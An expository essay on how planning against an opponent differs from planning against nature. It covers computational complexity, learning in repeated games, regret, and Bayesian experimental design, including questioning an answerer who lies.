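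A game can fairly be called leader-follower even if the follower isn't rational. *Stackelberg Evolutionary Games of Cancer Treatment* calls treatment a type of leader-follower game, although it explicitly does not model cancer cells as rational players. But used this way, the term covers two problems that make different demands on the leader. The physician benefits from foresight because the tumour responds to the doses she has given. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor responds to a policy the planner has yet to carry out, so the planner benefits from commitment, which requires her to leave $1,000 behind when doing so can no longer affect whether she gets the million.

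### Three separate properties

A rival in business or war usually responds to the planner's policy, has aims of its own and models the planner. These properties can occur in any combination, but they tend to occur together because a rival with something to gain has a reason to model the planner, and it often learns the policy through that model.

| Case | Responds to the policy itself? | Has aims? | Models the planner? |
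|---|---|---|---|
| The weather | No | No | No |
| A tumour under treatment | No | In a limited sense | No |
| A program that forecasts the planner's choices for nobody's use | No | No | Yes |
| A level-2 player in the guessing game | No | Yes | Yes |
| A gate that opens only for robots whose code contains a certain instruction | Yes | No | No |
| Hospital bacteria, if the history begins with the present patient | Yes | In a limited sense | No |
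| Newcomb's predictor | Yes | Not necessarily | Yes |
| A rational rival | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Tumours and bacteria have aims only in the sense that natural selection favours whatever grows fastest under the current conditions. An evolving population may count as an agent by Kenton and colleagues' test, since it would evolve differently if a drug killed different cells, but its individual cells needn't represent any goal.

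A response to the policy itself changes how the planner has to choose, while the other two properties mainly affect how she forecasts. The physician can use what she knows about natural selection to predict which cells will grow, without committing to a policy or attributing beliefs to the tumour.

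## What an opponent adds to the difficulty of computing and learning

A planner has to compute a good policy, and if it doesn't know the rules of its environment, it has to learn them first. One would expect both tasks to be harder when the environment contains an opponent.

### Taylor's comparison

In 2018, the AI researcher Jessica Taylor expressed this expectation mathematically. She compared decisions and zero-sum games to two classes of problem from complexity theory, the study of how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size.

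A yes-or-no question belongs to the class P if a computer can answer it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. It belongs to NP if every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, even if finding the proof takes far longer. Taylor's example is the knapsack problem, which is to decide whether any selection from a set of items with different weights and values stays below a given total weight and reaches a given total value. With 50 items, there are about 10^15 possible selections, but checking any one takes only two sums.

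A problem belongs to PSPACE if a computer can solve it using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. Taylor's example is whether the player with the light pieces in Reversi, on a board of any size, has a policy that guarantees a win. A computer can explore the lines of play one at a time, remembering only the current one. Every problem in NP is also in PSPACE. Most researchers believe that the hardest problems in PSPACE are harder than anything in NP, but nobody has proved it.

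A small formula shows the difference. Let x, y and z each be true or false, and suppose the planner succeeds if

(x or y) and (y or z) and not (y and z).

If the planner sets all three variables, the question is whether some values of x, y and z make the formula true, written ∃x ∃y ∃z, where ∃ means "there exists". Setting x and y to true and z to false works, and this is easy to check.

Now suppose an opponent sets y after seeing x, and the planner then sets z. The question becomes ∃x ∀y ∃z, where ∀ means "for all". The answer is still yes, but the planner needs a rule instead of a list of values. The rule is to make x true and then give z the opposite value to y. In a longer game, the rule must cover every combination of moves the opponent might make. If the opponent sets 30 variables, there can be about a billion combinations, so checking a proposed rule takes much more work than checking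 a packed bag.

Taylor concluded that the two kinds of problem require different ways of thinking. In a decision, a person can plan as far ahead as they like and do whatever seems likely to work. In a zero-sum game, they can plan only as far ahead as the opponent is unable to interfere, so they have to react quickly and check their plans for weaknesses. Taylor contrasted farming with border defence, and mechanical engineering with computer security. She placed high-reliability engineering in between, because the design has to work in many different conditions but no opponent is searching for the one that breaks it.

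### Chance in place of the opponent

One reader objected to Taylor that presenting a plan doesn't prove it has the highest expected utility. But a computer that could solve NP problems could find the best plan by repeatedly checking whether any plan has at least a given expected utility, then raising or lowering that threshold. This works if the computer can calculate the expected utility of any single plan in polynomial time, which it often can't for plans that have to react to many chance events.

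In *Games Against Nature* (1985), Christos Papadimitriou studied formulas like the one above, but with chance in place of the opponent. Suppose a fair coin sets y, and we ask whether the planner can succeed with a probability of at least 3/4. If the planner makes x true, it can always succeed by giving z the opposite value to y. If it makes x false, it succeeds only when y is true, which is half the time. The planner again needs a rule that covers each value of y. Papadimitriou proved that these problems are PSPACE-complete, meaning that they are in PSPACE and at least as hard as any other problem in it. Deciding formulas with an opponent is also PSPACE-complete.

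Whether it faces nature or an adversary, a planner has to prepare for many events it can't predict. But if the adversary is a program with fixed code and no random numbers, the planner can test a complete list of its own moves by running the program against them. Deciding whether the planner can win a zero-sum game against such a program is therefore in NP, at least if the game is short and the program is fast. So planning how to beat a known chess program in a limited number of moves can be computationally easier than planning how to farm in uncertain weather.

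Taylor's practical advice doesn't depend on the complexity classes. Suppose a machine has 20 switches and fails in exactly one of their 1,048,576 combinations. It fails about once in a million uses if chance sets the switches, but an opponent who finds the bad combination can make it fail every time. The designer therefore has much more reason to look for rare flaws when she has an opponent, even though chance can make her planning problem equally hard to compute.

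### How hard the standard problems are

The table gives the best-known results for the planning models described earlier and for some games, for comparison. EXP contains the problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, and NEXP contains those whose "yes" answers it can check in exponential time. PPAD contains certain searches for something that must exist, such as an equilibrium. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for the hardest problems in PPAD.

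| Problem | Conditions | Does anyone oppose the planner? | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDP | All states and probabilities listed; discounted rewards, or a horizon shorter than the number of states | No | P-complete |
| POMDP | Same listing; horizon shorter than the number of states | No | PSPACE-complete |
| POMDP with no time limit | Can any policy reach a goal with more than a given probability? | No | Undecidable |
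| Decentralised POMDP | At least two agents with the same reward but separate observations; horizon shorter than the number of states | No | NEXP-complete |
| One-shot zero-sum game | Two players; payoffs listed in a table | Yes | In P |
| Finding any Nash equilibrium | Two players; payoffs listed in a table; any mixture of interests | Sometimes | PPAD-complete |
| Is there an equilibrium that gives both players at least a given payoff? | Two players; payoffs listed in a table | Sometimes | NP-complete |
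| Reversi | Boards of any size | Yes | PSPACE-complete |
| Chess | Boards of any size; no limit on the number of moves | Yes | EXP-complete |

Planning against nature can be computationally harder than planning against an opponent. The hardest problem in the table has no second agent, yet it is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer every case correctly, however long it runs. A one-shot zero-sum game has an opponent, but a computer can solve it quickly by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a quantity under constraints.

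The agents in a decentralised POMDP share one objective. Their problem is hard because each must act on its own observations without knowing what the others have seen, and their policies must work together. The problem is an ordinary POMDP if there is only one agent or if the agents can freely share everything they observe.

Measuring what an opponent adds requires keeping the rest of the problem the same. One such comparison uses two-player games in which each player chooses once and a short program gives the payoffs because a table would be too long. If the other player's choice is known, deciding whether a player can get at least a given payoff is NP-complete. If that choice isn't known and the game is zero-sum, deciding whether the player can guarantee a given average payoff is EXP-complete. If the players have mixed interests, deciding whether some equilibrium gives both at least a given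 payoff is NEXP-complete. Adding an opponent also seems to make an MDP harder to solve. When the opponent controls some of the states, no known polynomial-time method works for every discount factor.

An opponent can therefore make a problem harder, as Taylor expected, but so can chance, missing information or a partner with different observations. Planning against an opponent may also require a large model, as in interactive POMDPs, where the planner tracks the other agent's beliefs. In robust MDPs, where the opponent is imaginary, the difficulty depends on which unfavorable conditions that opponent can combine.

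All these results concern the hardest cases, so a planner's own case may be much easier even if the general problem is PSPACE-complete. For example, most randomly generated formulas with three variables in each clause are easy to settle if they have very few or very many clauses per variable. The hard ones cluster around 4.2 clauses per variable.

### Learning what the environment does

A planner that doesn't know its environment can start with a set of hypotheses, give each a prior probability and update by Bayes' rule. If the true hypothesis μ has a prior probability of w, the planner's own forecast ξ, which averages over all the hypotheses, satisfies

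ξ(o₁, …, oₙ) ≥ w × μ(o₁, …, oₙ)

for every sequence of observations, however long. Suppose the planner gives a probability of only 1/2 to an event that the true hypothesis makes certain. Each such mistake halves the ratio of ξ to μ, and the ratio can't fall below w. If w is 1/1,000, the planner can make this mistake at most nine times, because a tenth would reduce the ratio to 1/1,024.

The planner doesn't have to assume that the future will resemble the past. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that a planner's forecasts converge on the truth even in a changing environment, as long as one of its hypotheses describes the changes correctly. But the planner learns only about the results of acts it takes. For example, a chemist who never heats a compound may never find out what heat does to it.

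The same reasoning works for an opponent if one of the hypotheses describes the opponent's policy. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, considered players who repeat a game forever, each knowing its own payoffs and playing a best response to its beliefs about the others. If each player gives positive probability to the strategies the others are really using, a condition the paper calls a grain of truth, they will all eventually predict play accurately. Their play will then come close to a Nash equilibrium, even if none of them assumed at the start that the others were playing one.

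### The grain-of-truth problem

A planner usually can't know its opponent's strategy in advance, so it needs a set of hypotheses wide enough to include that strategy. The opponent has the same problem, and its best response depends on its own hypotheses about the planner. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best responses of players who believe that everyone is using a strategy from the set.

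*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small set of strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which two players can learn to predict each other. Under each strategy, a player cooperates until some chosen round, or until the other defects, and defects forever after that. The best response to a rival who plans to defect first in round 10 is to defect in round 9, and the best response to one who never plans to defect first is never to do so either. For a player who is unsure of the rival's plan, the best response is to cooperate until a defection is likely enough, and then defect. The players can learn to predict each other because all of these responses are in the set.

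If tit-for-tat is added to the set, a player's best plan can fall outside it. Suppose a player thinks her rival is equally likely to be playing tit-for-tat or planning a first defection in round 10. With the payoffs used earlier (3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 5 and 0 if only one defects) and a discount factor of 0.9, her best plan is to defect in round 9 and then offer to cooperate again in round 10, in case the rival is playing tit-for-tat and will forgive her. This plan isn't in the set, because tit-for-tat never defects first and the other strategies never forgive. A rival who considered only the strategies in the set would have given her plan zero probability.

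Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed that the difficulty is widespread. He started from the fact that no forecasting method works against every opponent. For any rule that predicts whether an opponent will go left or right, there is a strategy that goes right whenever the rule gives left the higher probability, and left otherwise. The rule's probability is then wrong by at least 1/2 in every round. A player can therefore learn to predict only some of the possible strategies, which Nachbar called "conventional".

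He required the conventional sets to be neutral. Roughly, they must treat the two players alike, must not depend on the payoffs, and must contain any trivial variant of a strategy they contain, such as the one that swaps left and right. A set that contains a randomising strategy must also contain a deterministic strategy that uses only moves the randomising one might make. The strategies that remember only the last ten rounds form a neutral set, and so do the strategies that a finite computer program can follow.

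Nachbar proved that in many games, no beliefs let both players learn to predict every conventional strategy and also have a conventional best response. In the coin game, for example, every deterministic way of guessing loses every round to some opposing strategy. A player who could predict that strategy would not lose every round to it, so she can find her way of guessing optimal only if she is convinced that her opponent won't use that strategy. But if her way of guessing is conventional, neutrality makes at least one strategy that beats it in every round conventional too. Randomising doesn't help, because if a random strategy is a best response to her beliefs, so is every deterministic strategy it might produce.

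Suppose each player in the coin game thinks the other is tossing a coin of unknown bias. The guesser's best response is to count the opponent's past choices and guess the more common side. The opponent's best response is to count the guesses and lay the less common side. Neither is tossing a coin, so each is playing a strategy the other has ruled out. Their counts will tend towards half heads and half tails, but their moves will come in long runs that neither player's hypotheses can explain.

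Dean Foster and Peyton Young found a different obstacle in 2001. Suppose a tiny random amount is added to each payoff in the coin game before play begins, and each player knows only its own payoffs. A rational player randomises only if both sides of the coin are worth exactly the same to it. The random amounts make such a tie almost impossible, so both players make definite choices. If each could predict the other's choice, each would use the prediction to win, but they can't both win the same round. Foster and Young proved that in games like this, rational players almost never learn to predict each other or come close to equilibrium.

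These theorems leave learning possible in some games. Nachbar (2003) extended his result to a wider range of conditions in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*. Norman (2022) replied in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* that players need to be able to predict only optimal play, not every strategy in the set. He showed that this is possible in an important class of games that includes coordination games, where players benefit from matching each other's choices. Nachbar claimed only that one can't rule out failure, not that it is likely.

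The players in these repeated games respond only to the history of play, so each faces a policy-invariant environment. They fail to learn because their opponents are as capable as they are. A planner studying nature can add hypotheses without making nature more complicated, but when a player adds hypotheses about an equally capable opponent, her best response may become more complicated, and the opponent then needs more hypotheses to predict her.

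### Programs that can predict each other

If two programs each try to predict the other by running a copy of it, neither finishes, because each copy must in turn run a copy of the other program. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) introduced a theoretical device that avoids this. A program can use a reflective oracle to check whether another program will output 1 with probability above some number p, even if the other program uses the same oracle. The oracle must answer correctly if the probability is above or below p, but it may answer at random if the probability is exactly p.

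This freedom prevents a paradox. Imagine a program that queries the oracle on whether the program is more than 50% likely to output 1, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any definite answer would be wrong. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 50%, which is consistent with the oracle's rules. The players in the coin game reach equilibrium by randomising in the same way.

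Leike and colleagues used these oracles to solve the grain-of-truth problem. Their set contains every computable strategy and the best responses of players who spread their beliefs over the whole set. But they found that a grain of truth isn't enough if the players don't know what game they are in. A player may believe that any change in how it plays will bring zero reward forever, and so never test the belief. In their example, one player in the coin game repeats heads, heads, tails while the other always plays heads. The first player scores whenever the sides match, so it wins two-thirds of the rounds. Either player could do better by changing, but neither tries because each expects to get nothing afterward.

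Leike and colleagues therefore had the players use Thompson sampling. A player picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acts for a while as though it were true before picking again. This makes the player try actions it would otherwise avoid. They proved that if every player does this, the probability that each is playing close to a best response tends to 1 in any computable game.

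Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, completed the proof for ordinary Bayesian players who know which repeated game they are playing. They also explain why the earlier theorems don't apply to the construction. The construction violates Nachbar's condition on randomising strategies, because the set contains a random strategy that no deterministic strategy in the set can imitate. Foster and Young's argument requires payoffs that chance can change by any real number, which computable games don't allow. The oracle can also adjust the players' beliefs so that two choices are worth exactly the same, which gives rational players a reason to randomise.

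However, all the players have to use the same oracle, and there are many possible ones. Wyeth and colleagues admit that this assumption is hard to justify, although they suggest that it might suit members of a common culture. Nachbar had argued that players who both predict and optimise must be close to equilibrium before they start learning, and sharing an oracle is one way to arrange this. The construction proves that capable players can hold consistent beliefs about each other, but it doesn't show how strangers would come to hold them. It is also far from practical. A computer can approximate one of these oracles as closely as anyone likes, but it can't calculate how close the approximation is.

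Meulemans and colleagues extend the construction to players that predict their own actions as well as everyone else's. Such a player reasons like someone applying evidential decision theory to Newcomb's problem. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, it expects the copy to make the same choice, so it cooperates for a payoff of 3 rather than defecting for 1. These players still learn to predict each other, but they don't necessarily converge on a Nash equilibrium.

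### Regret

A planner can also learn without hypotheses about its opponent, by favouring the acts that have worked best so far. Learning theorists usually judge such methods by their regret, which is how much more the planner would have earned by repeating the best single act in every round against the same sequence of opponent moves. In 10,000 rounds of the coin game, a good method keeps its expected regret below 59 points, or less than 0.006 points per round, whatever the opponent does.

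But a real opponent might have moved differently if the planner had. A planner that defects against tit-for-tat for 100 rounds earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the others, for a total of 104. Against the same moves by tit-for-tat, cooperating in every round would have earned only 3, so the planner's regret is zero. Yet if the planner had cooperated from the start, it would have earned 300, because tit-for-tat would have cooperated too.

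Raman Arora, Ofer Dekel and Ambuj Tewari therefore proposed a different measure, policy regret, in 2012. It compares the planner's total with what the planner would have earned by repeating one act from the beginning, given how the opponent would have replied. The planner that defected against tit-for-tat has a policy regret of 196.

If the opponent remembers only a fixed number of recent rounds, a planner can keep its policy regret small by repeating each act for a long block of rounds. The opponent soon forgets the previous act, so for most of the block the planner sees responses to the new one. Arora, Dekel and Tewari proved that policy regret then grows in proportion to T^(2/3), where T is the number of rounds, so regret per round shrinks towards zero as play continues.

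They also proved that no method can achieve this against every opponent with an unlimited memory. For any method, some opponent will make policy regret grow in proportion to T, so the planner's average loss never disappears. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, one opponent might always cooperate, while another cooperates until the planner defects once and then defects forever. The two opponents behave identically until the planner defects. Against the first, a planner that never defects earns 3 per round when it could have earned 5. Against the second, a planner that defects early earns at most 1 per round from then on when it could have earned 3. Deciding at random when to defect doesn't solve the problem, because the planner will still lose an average of about 1 per round against at least one of the two.

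This is consistent with the Thompson sampling result. Leike and colleagues compare a player's policy with the best one available from its current position. Once a player has provoked an unforgiving opponent, the best it can do is defect. Policy regret also counts what the player lost by getting into that position.

The unforgiving opponent needs only a rule that makes one act irreversible, not aims or a model of the planner. The same problem can arise in planning against nature. A biologist with a single piece of ancient tissue may know that a harsher chemical will either extract far more DNA or destroy the piece, but she can't find out which without risking it. If she has a hundred similar pieces, she can test the chemical on one. Likewise, a player can test defection safely if there are plenty of similar opponents who won't hear about it.

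## Choosing experiments as a decision against nature

The biologist with a hundred similar pieces of tissue can use some of them for experiments, but she still has to decide which tests to run and in what order. Statisticians have had a general theory of such choices since the 1950s. It scores each possible experiment by how much the experimenter can expect to learn from it.

### Expected information gain

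Wald judged experiments partly by the losses from the decisions that follow them. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, considered experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach a decision. His measure of information, derived from Claude Shannon's work on communication, depends on what the experimenter already believes, expressed as a prior.

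Let θ stand for the unknown fact, such as which compound is in a bottle, and p(θ) for the probability the experimenter gives to each possibility. Her uncertainty is the entropy

H[p(θ)] = −Σ p(θ) log₂ p(θ).

Entropy is zero if she is certain, and it is highest when all the possibilities are equally likely. Two equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 1 bit, and eight have an entropy of 3 bits.

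An experiment with design x gives a result y, and Bayes' rule then turns p(θ) into the updated probabilities p(θ | x, y). The experimenter doesn't know the result in advance, so she averages over the results she might get. The expected information gain (EIG) is the average amount by which the experiment will reduce her entropy:

EIG(x) = H[p(θ)] − Σ p(y | x) H[p(θ | x, y)]

A surprising result can leave her less certain than before, but the average reduction is never negative.

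Foster, Ivanova and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Adaptive Design*, also give the formula in an equivalent form:

EIG(x) = average of [log p(y | θ, x) − log p(y | x)]

The average runs over the possible values of θ and the results each might produce. In this form, a good experiment has a result that the experimenter can't predict now but could if she knew θ. A gauge that gives random readings is useless because knowing θ wouldn't help her predict them. So is a test that is bound to come out positive, because she can already predict its result.

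### Four hypotheses and a hider

Suppose a chemist has an unlabelled sample that is compound A, B, C or D, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. She has a test for any yes-or-no question about which compound it is, and the tests are never wrong. The entropy is

1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 bits.

When tests are never wrong, the expected gain from a question is the entropy of its answer, so the best yes-or-no questions have an even chance of a yes. "Is it A?" has an even chance, so its expected gain is 1 bit. "Is it A or B?" has a three in four chance of a yes, so its expected gain is only 0.81 bits.

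The chemist could ask about the most likely compound first, then the next most likely, and so on. Or she could split the four compounds into two pairs and then split the remaining pair.

| Compound | Probability | Questions if she asks about the likeliest first | Questions if she splits the set evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 1/4 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 1/8 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 1/8 | 3 | 2 |
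| Average | | 1.75 | 2 |

No plan averages fewer than 1.75 questions. Dagan, Filmus and colleagues (2021) note in *The entropy of lies* that the best plan for a known set of probabilities is a Huffman code, which programmers use to compress files. To construct it, the chemist joins the two least likely possibilities into one and repeats this until only one is left. Here she joins C to D, then adds B, then A, and her questions undo these steps, starting with the last. The best average always lies between the entropy and the entropy plus one. In this example it equals the entropy, because every question has an even chance of a yes.

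Now suppose that someone who knows the chemist's order of questions chooses the compound and wants her to need as many questions as possible. If she asks about the likeliest first, the hider will choose C or D, and she will need three questions. If she splits the set evenly, she will need two. If she asks about the compounds in a random order, she will need 2.25 on average, whichever one the hider chooses. Two is the lowest average she can guarantee, because if the hider picks each compound a quarter of the time, the entropy is 2 bits and no plan can average fewer than two questions.

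The better plan therefore depends on where the probabilities come from. If half the unlabelled bottles in the storeroom contain A because the laboratory buys more of it, asking about A first saves a quarter of a question on average, and the chemist loses that saving if she plans for a hider. If a hider produced the same proportions in the past, they are no better a guide than the record in the coin game, and ignoring the hider means asking one extra question every time.

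EIG gives all bits equal value, which may not suit the chemist. If D is the only toxic compound and she cares about nothing else, she should first ask "Is it D?", although the expected gain is only 0.54 bits. She can correct for this by defining θ as whether the sample is toxic instead of which compound it is. The expected gain is then still 0.54 bits for "Is it D?" but only 0.14 bits for "Is it A?". Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning*, allow for this by letting the experimenter choose a target, which can be the unknown quantities themselves or predictions of future results.

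### A hidden state that never changes

A series of experiments fits the definition of a POMDP. The hidden state is θ, the acts are the designs x, and the observation function is p(y | θ, x), the probability of result y given θ and x. The transition rule keeps θ the same whatever the experimenter does. *Step-DAD* (Hedman, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work that treats adaptive design as an MDP. In that MDP, the state is either the experimenter's current beliefs or the history of experiments, and the reward for each experiment is its expected information gain.

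In a standard POMDP, the reward depends on the hidden state and the act, but here it depends on the beliefs. This doesn't prevent the planner from using the Bellman equation. If b stands for the current beliefs and n for the number of experiments left,

V(b, n) = max over x of [ EIG(x; b) + Σ p(y | b, x) V(b′, n − 1) ],

where b′ stands for the beliefs after result y. Foster and colleagues prove that the information expected from a whole series is the sum of the gains expected at each step. In the chemist's first plan, the first question gains 1 bit. She needs the second question half the time and the third a quarter of the time, and each gains 1 bit when she asks it, so the total is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75 bits.

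A planner that always chooses the experiment with the highest immediate gain leaves out the second term of the equation. Foster and colleagues give the example of using two cuts to divide a line into three pieces that are as equal as possible. Someone who thinks only about the first cut will make it in the middle and end up with a half and two quarters. Cutting at one third and two thirds gives equal pieces, but the first cut looks worse when it is made.

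The same thing can happen in diagnosis. Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, trained a language model to ask questions to identify a disease. When they rewarded it for the information gained over two steps, it learned to ask first for context that was uninformative by itself but made the next question more useful. It did much better than a model rewarded for one step at a time. Choosing experiments can therefore require foresight, but the only later choices the experimenter has to foresee are her own.

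The probability of a series of results, given θ and the experimenter's policy π, is

p(y₁, …, y_T | θ, π) = p(y₁ | θ, x₁) × … × p(y_T | θ, x_T).

The policy affects the results only through the designs it selects, so the environment is policy-invariant. The mathematics uses only a prior, a probability for each result, a set of designs and a policy, with no term for what another agent wants, believes or expects.

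Because the hidden state never changes, the best next experiment doesn't depend on the order of the past ones, as Foster and colleagues prove. Order does matter when a physician treats a tumour, because each dose changes the hidden state.

### Learning a policy in advance

Applying the theory exactly takes a lot of calculation. After every result, the planner must update its beliefs and search for the next design, and estimating the gain from a single design requires an average within an average. This is too slow for a survey that adapts to each person's answers, because people would have to wait between questions.

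Foster and colleagues avoid the delay by training a neural network before the first real experiment. They draw a value of θ from the prior to serve as the true value, let the network choose designs one after another, and simulate the results. The network's score depends on how much more probable the simulated record is under the true value than on average across a set containing that value and many others drawn from the prior. The average score is a lower bound on the expected information gain, and the bound gets tighter as the number of alternatives grows.

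Foster and colleagues tested the method on locating two hidden sources of a signal that weakens with distance, using 30 measurements. The network learned to explore in a spiral until it detected a strong signal, then to take several measurements close together. Its total expected gain was at least 10.9, compared with about 8.8 for the best fixed set of locations and 8.3 for random ones. A conventional method that recalculated after every measurement also scored about 8.8, but took 8,963 seconds to choose the 30 locations, compared with 0.05 seconds for the network. Foster and colleagues suggest that the network did better because it could look ahead and didn't need to approximate the updated beliefs at each step.

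A network trained in advance relies on the prior being roughly right. As Hedman and colleagues moved the true source further from where the prior had put it, the network's information gain fell almost to zero. Their method pauses during the experiment, updates the prior with the data collected so far and retrains the network for the remaining steps. Even with a correct prior, retraining after the sixth of ten measurements raised the gain from 7.04 to 7.76 in a search for one source. In a simulated study of how people weigh smaller rewards now against larger ones later, retraining after ten of 20 questions raised it from 4.78 to 6.71.

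*JADAI* (2025) extends the method by training the network that chooses the experiments together with another that draws conclusions from them. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026), another extension, also rewards the policy for the total gain over a series of experiments, so that it accounts for the long-term effects of each choice.

Zhao and colleagues let the experimenter supply outside knowledge when the experiment begins, either as a prior or as records of earlier runs. A filter compares each earlier run with the results so far and discards those that don't fit. In one test, each method had ten questions to work out how a simulated shopper values different goods. Each method's score is a lower bound on the information gain, and choosing questions at random scored 9.05.

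| Method | No earlier runs | Five relevant runs | Five irrelevant runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep adaptive design | 11.52 | 5.16 | 5.40 |
| RL-BOED, trained by reinforcement learning | 14.34 | 2.56 | 2.84 |
| ALINE, which also learns to draw conclusions | 13.37 | 13.07 | 10.16 |
| Zhao and colleagues' method | 13.46 | 13.93 | 13.14 |

The older methods had no way to use earlier runs, so Zhao and colleagues added them to the record of the current experiment. Unsurprisingly, this worked poorly with networks that hadn't been trained on such records. The new method handles outside knowledge far better, but its best score is still lower than RL-BOED's score without any. The irrelevant runs came from shoppers drawn at random, and Zhao and colleagues didn't test runs that someone had made up to get past the filter.

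Kriz and colleagues applied the same theory to questions in ordinary language. They trained a small language model to play Twenty Questions, with expected information gain as the reward. A larger model, GPT-5, estimated the probability of each answer for each of 200 animals. The small model took 38.9 seconds a game, while a method that calculates the gain from each question during play took 2,376 seconds and solved fewer games in most categories.

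They then trained a version on lists of diseases and had it question a simulated patient. A separate model made the diagnosis from the answers. Accuracy rose from 90.5% to 94.7% on 95 skin cases and from 84.8% to 90.2% on 92 cases from other specialties. These are gains of four and five correct diagnoses, which could easily be due to chance, although the diagnosing model also assigned higher confidence to the right answer.

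The list of hypotheses matters a great deal. When Kriz and colleagues trained a model on a list that contained only mammals, "Is it a mammal?" had an expected gain of about zero, so nothing in the training favored asking it. The trained model did worse than the untrained one at guessing animals that weren't mammals. Even at guessing mammals, it did worse than a model trained on animals of all kinds.

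An estimate of information gain is only as good as the model behind it. Hedman and colleagues point out that these methods rely on the model twice, once to simulate results and again to judge how informative those results are. This is a serious weakness, but a better model of the subject would remedy it, and building one doesn't require thinking about opponents.

### Random errors and deliberate lies

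Real tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose a test gives the wrong answer 40% of the time, and each error is independent of the others. The experimenter can repeat the test and take the majority answer, which will be right more than 99% of the time after 151 repetitions. She can make the chance of a mistake as small as she likes by repeating the test more times. If she knows that a test is wrong 60% of the time, she can reverse each answer and then take the majority. Repetition fails only at an error rate of exactly 50%, because the answers then contain no information.

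Repeating a question works much less well against someone who chooses when to lie than against random error. Suppose the experimenter wants to identify one of 1,024 numbers by asking about each of its ten binary digits 100 times. If a random 10% of the 1,000 answers are wrong, the chance that the majority is wrong about any digit is less than one in a trillion. A liar allowed 100 false answers can use them all on one digit and reverse every answer about it. Even 50 lies are enough to split the answers about that digit evenly, so that the experimenter has to guess.

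If an answerer can lie only a fixed number of times, the questioner can still identify the right item, but she may need more questions. Dagan and colleagues give a formula for the number she needs if at most k answers may be false. For about a million equally likely items, it is roughly 20 + 4.3k questions.

The outcome is different if the number of permitted lies grows with the number of questions. In *Three Thresholds for a Liar*, Spencer and Winkler (1992) studied a game in which the questioner may ask any yes-or-no questions and must identify the item with certainty. They found that the share of lies she can overcome depends on the rules.

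| Rules for the liar | The questioner can always win if the share of lies is below |
|---|---|
| The share of lies may not exceed the limit at any point in the game | 1/2 |
| Only the total number of lies has a limit | 1/3 |
| Only the total has a limit, and the liar sees all the questions before answering any | 1/4 |

Only the first rule prevents the liar from beginning with a burst of lies. Under the last rule, the liar can see where lies will do the most damage, and the questioner can't follow up on suspicious answers.

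*On Playing "Twenty Questions" with a Liar* (Dhagat, Gács and Winkler, 1991) gives a method of questioning that explains the limit of 1/3. The questioner keeps a range that she currently believes contains the number, and asks whether the number is in the left half. If the answer is yes, she moves to that half. If the answer is no, she asks whether the number is in the right half, and moves there if the answer is yes.

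If both answers are no, they contradict the earlier answer that put the number in this range. At least one of the three must be a lie, so the questioner discards all three and goes back to the previous range. One lie can therefore waste at most three questions. If fewer than a third of the answers may be lies, some questions are always left over for narrowing the range. When only one number remains, she keeps asking about it until it could be wrong only if the liar had told more lies than the rules allow.

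With 1,024 numbers, this method needs at most 84 questions if 25% of the answers may be lies, and at most 210 if 30% may be. As the allowed share of lies approaches 1/3, the number of questions grows without limit.

The liar can win if a third of the answers may be lies. Suppose there are 30 questions and ten permitted lies, and the liar concentrates on three numbers. The liar gives whichever answer is true of at least two of them, so each answer would be a lie for at most one of the three. To rule out a number, the questioner needs 11 answers that would be lies if that number were correct. Once she has ruled out one number, at most 19 answers can count against the other two. The liar can divide these so that neither number has more than ten against it, so both are still possible at the end.

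Random errors at a rate of 40% therefore only mean that the experimenter must ask more questions, but a liar who gives the same share of false answers can defeat her under two of the three sets of rules. Part of the difference is that the liar's game requires her to be certain, whereas with random errors she can become as confident as she likes but never certain. But the liar's main advantage is choosing which answers are false. Letting nature see all the questions in advance would change nothing, because its errors would still fall at random rather than where they do the most harm.

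Measurement errors can be systematic as well as random. If a thermometer always reads two degrees too high, repeating the measurement won't correct the error. But the experimenter can find it by testing the thermometer in melting ice, because the error is the same whether or not the thermometer is being tested. A similar check could fail with a liar, who might recognise it and answer honestly only during the test.

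### The argument from four premises

The theory suggests an argument that choosing experiments requires only planning against nature. It has four premises:

1. The fact sought is fixed.
2. The apparatus does not respond to the experimenter's plan.
3. The experimenter is the one to be convinced.
4. Nobody else's choices change the value of the answer.

If all four premises are true, the experimenter can find her best policy without modelling another mind. The first two imply that the chance of each result depends only on the fact, the experiments so far and the current design, so the environment is policy-invariant. The third implies that the uncertainty that matters is her own, which she can calculate from her own beliefs. The fourth implies that the value of reducing that uncertainty doesn't depend on anyone else's decisions. Her problem is therefore a POMDP with information as the reward.

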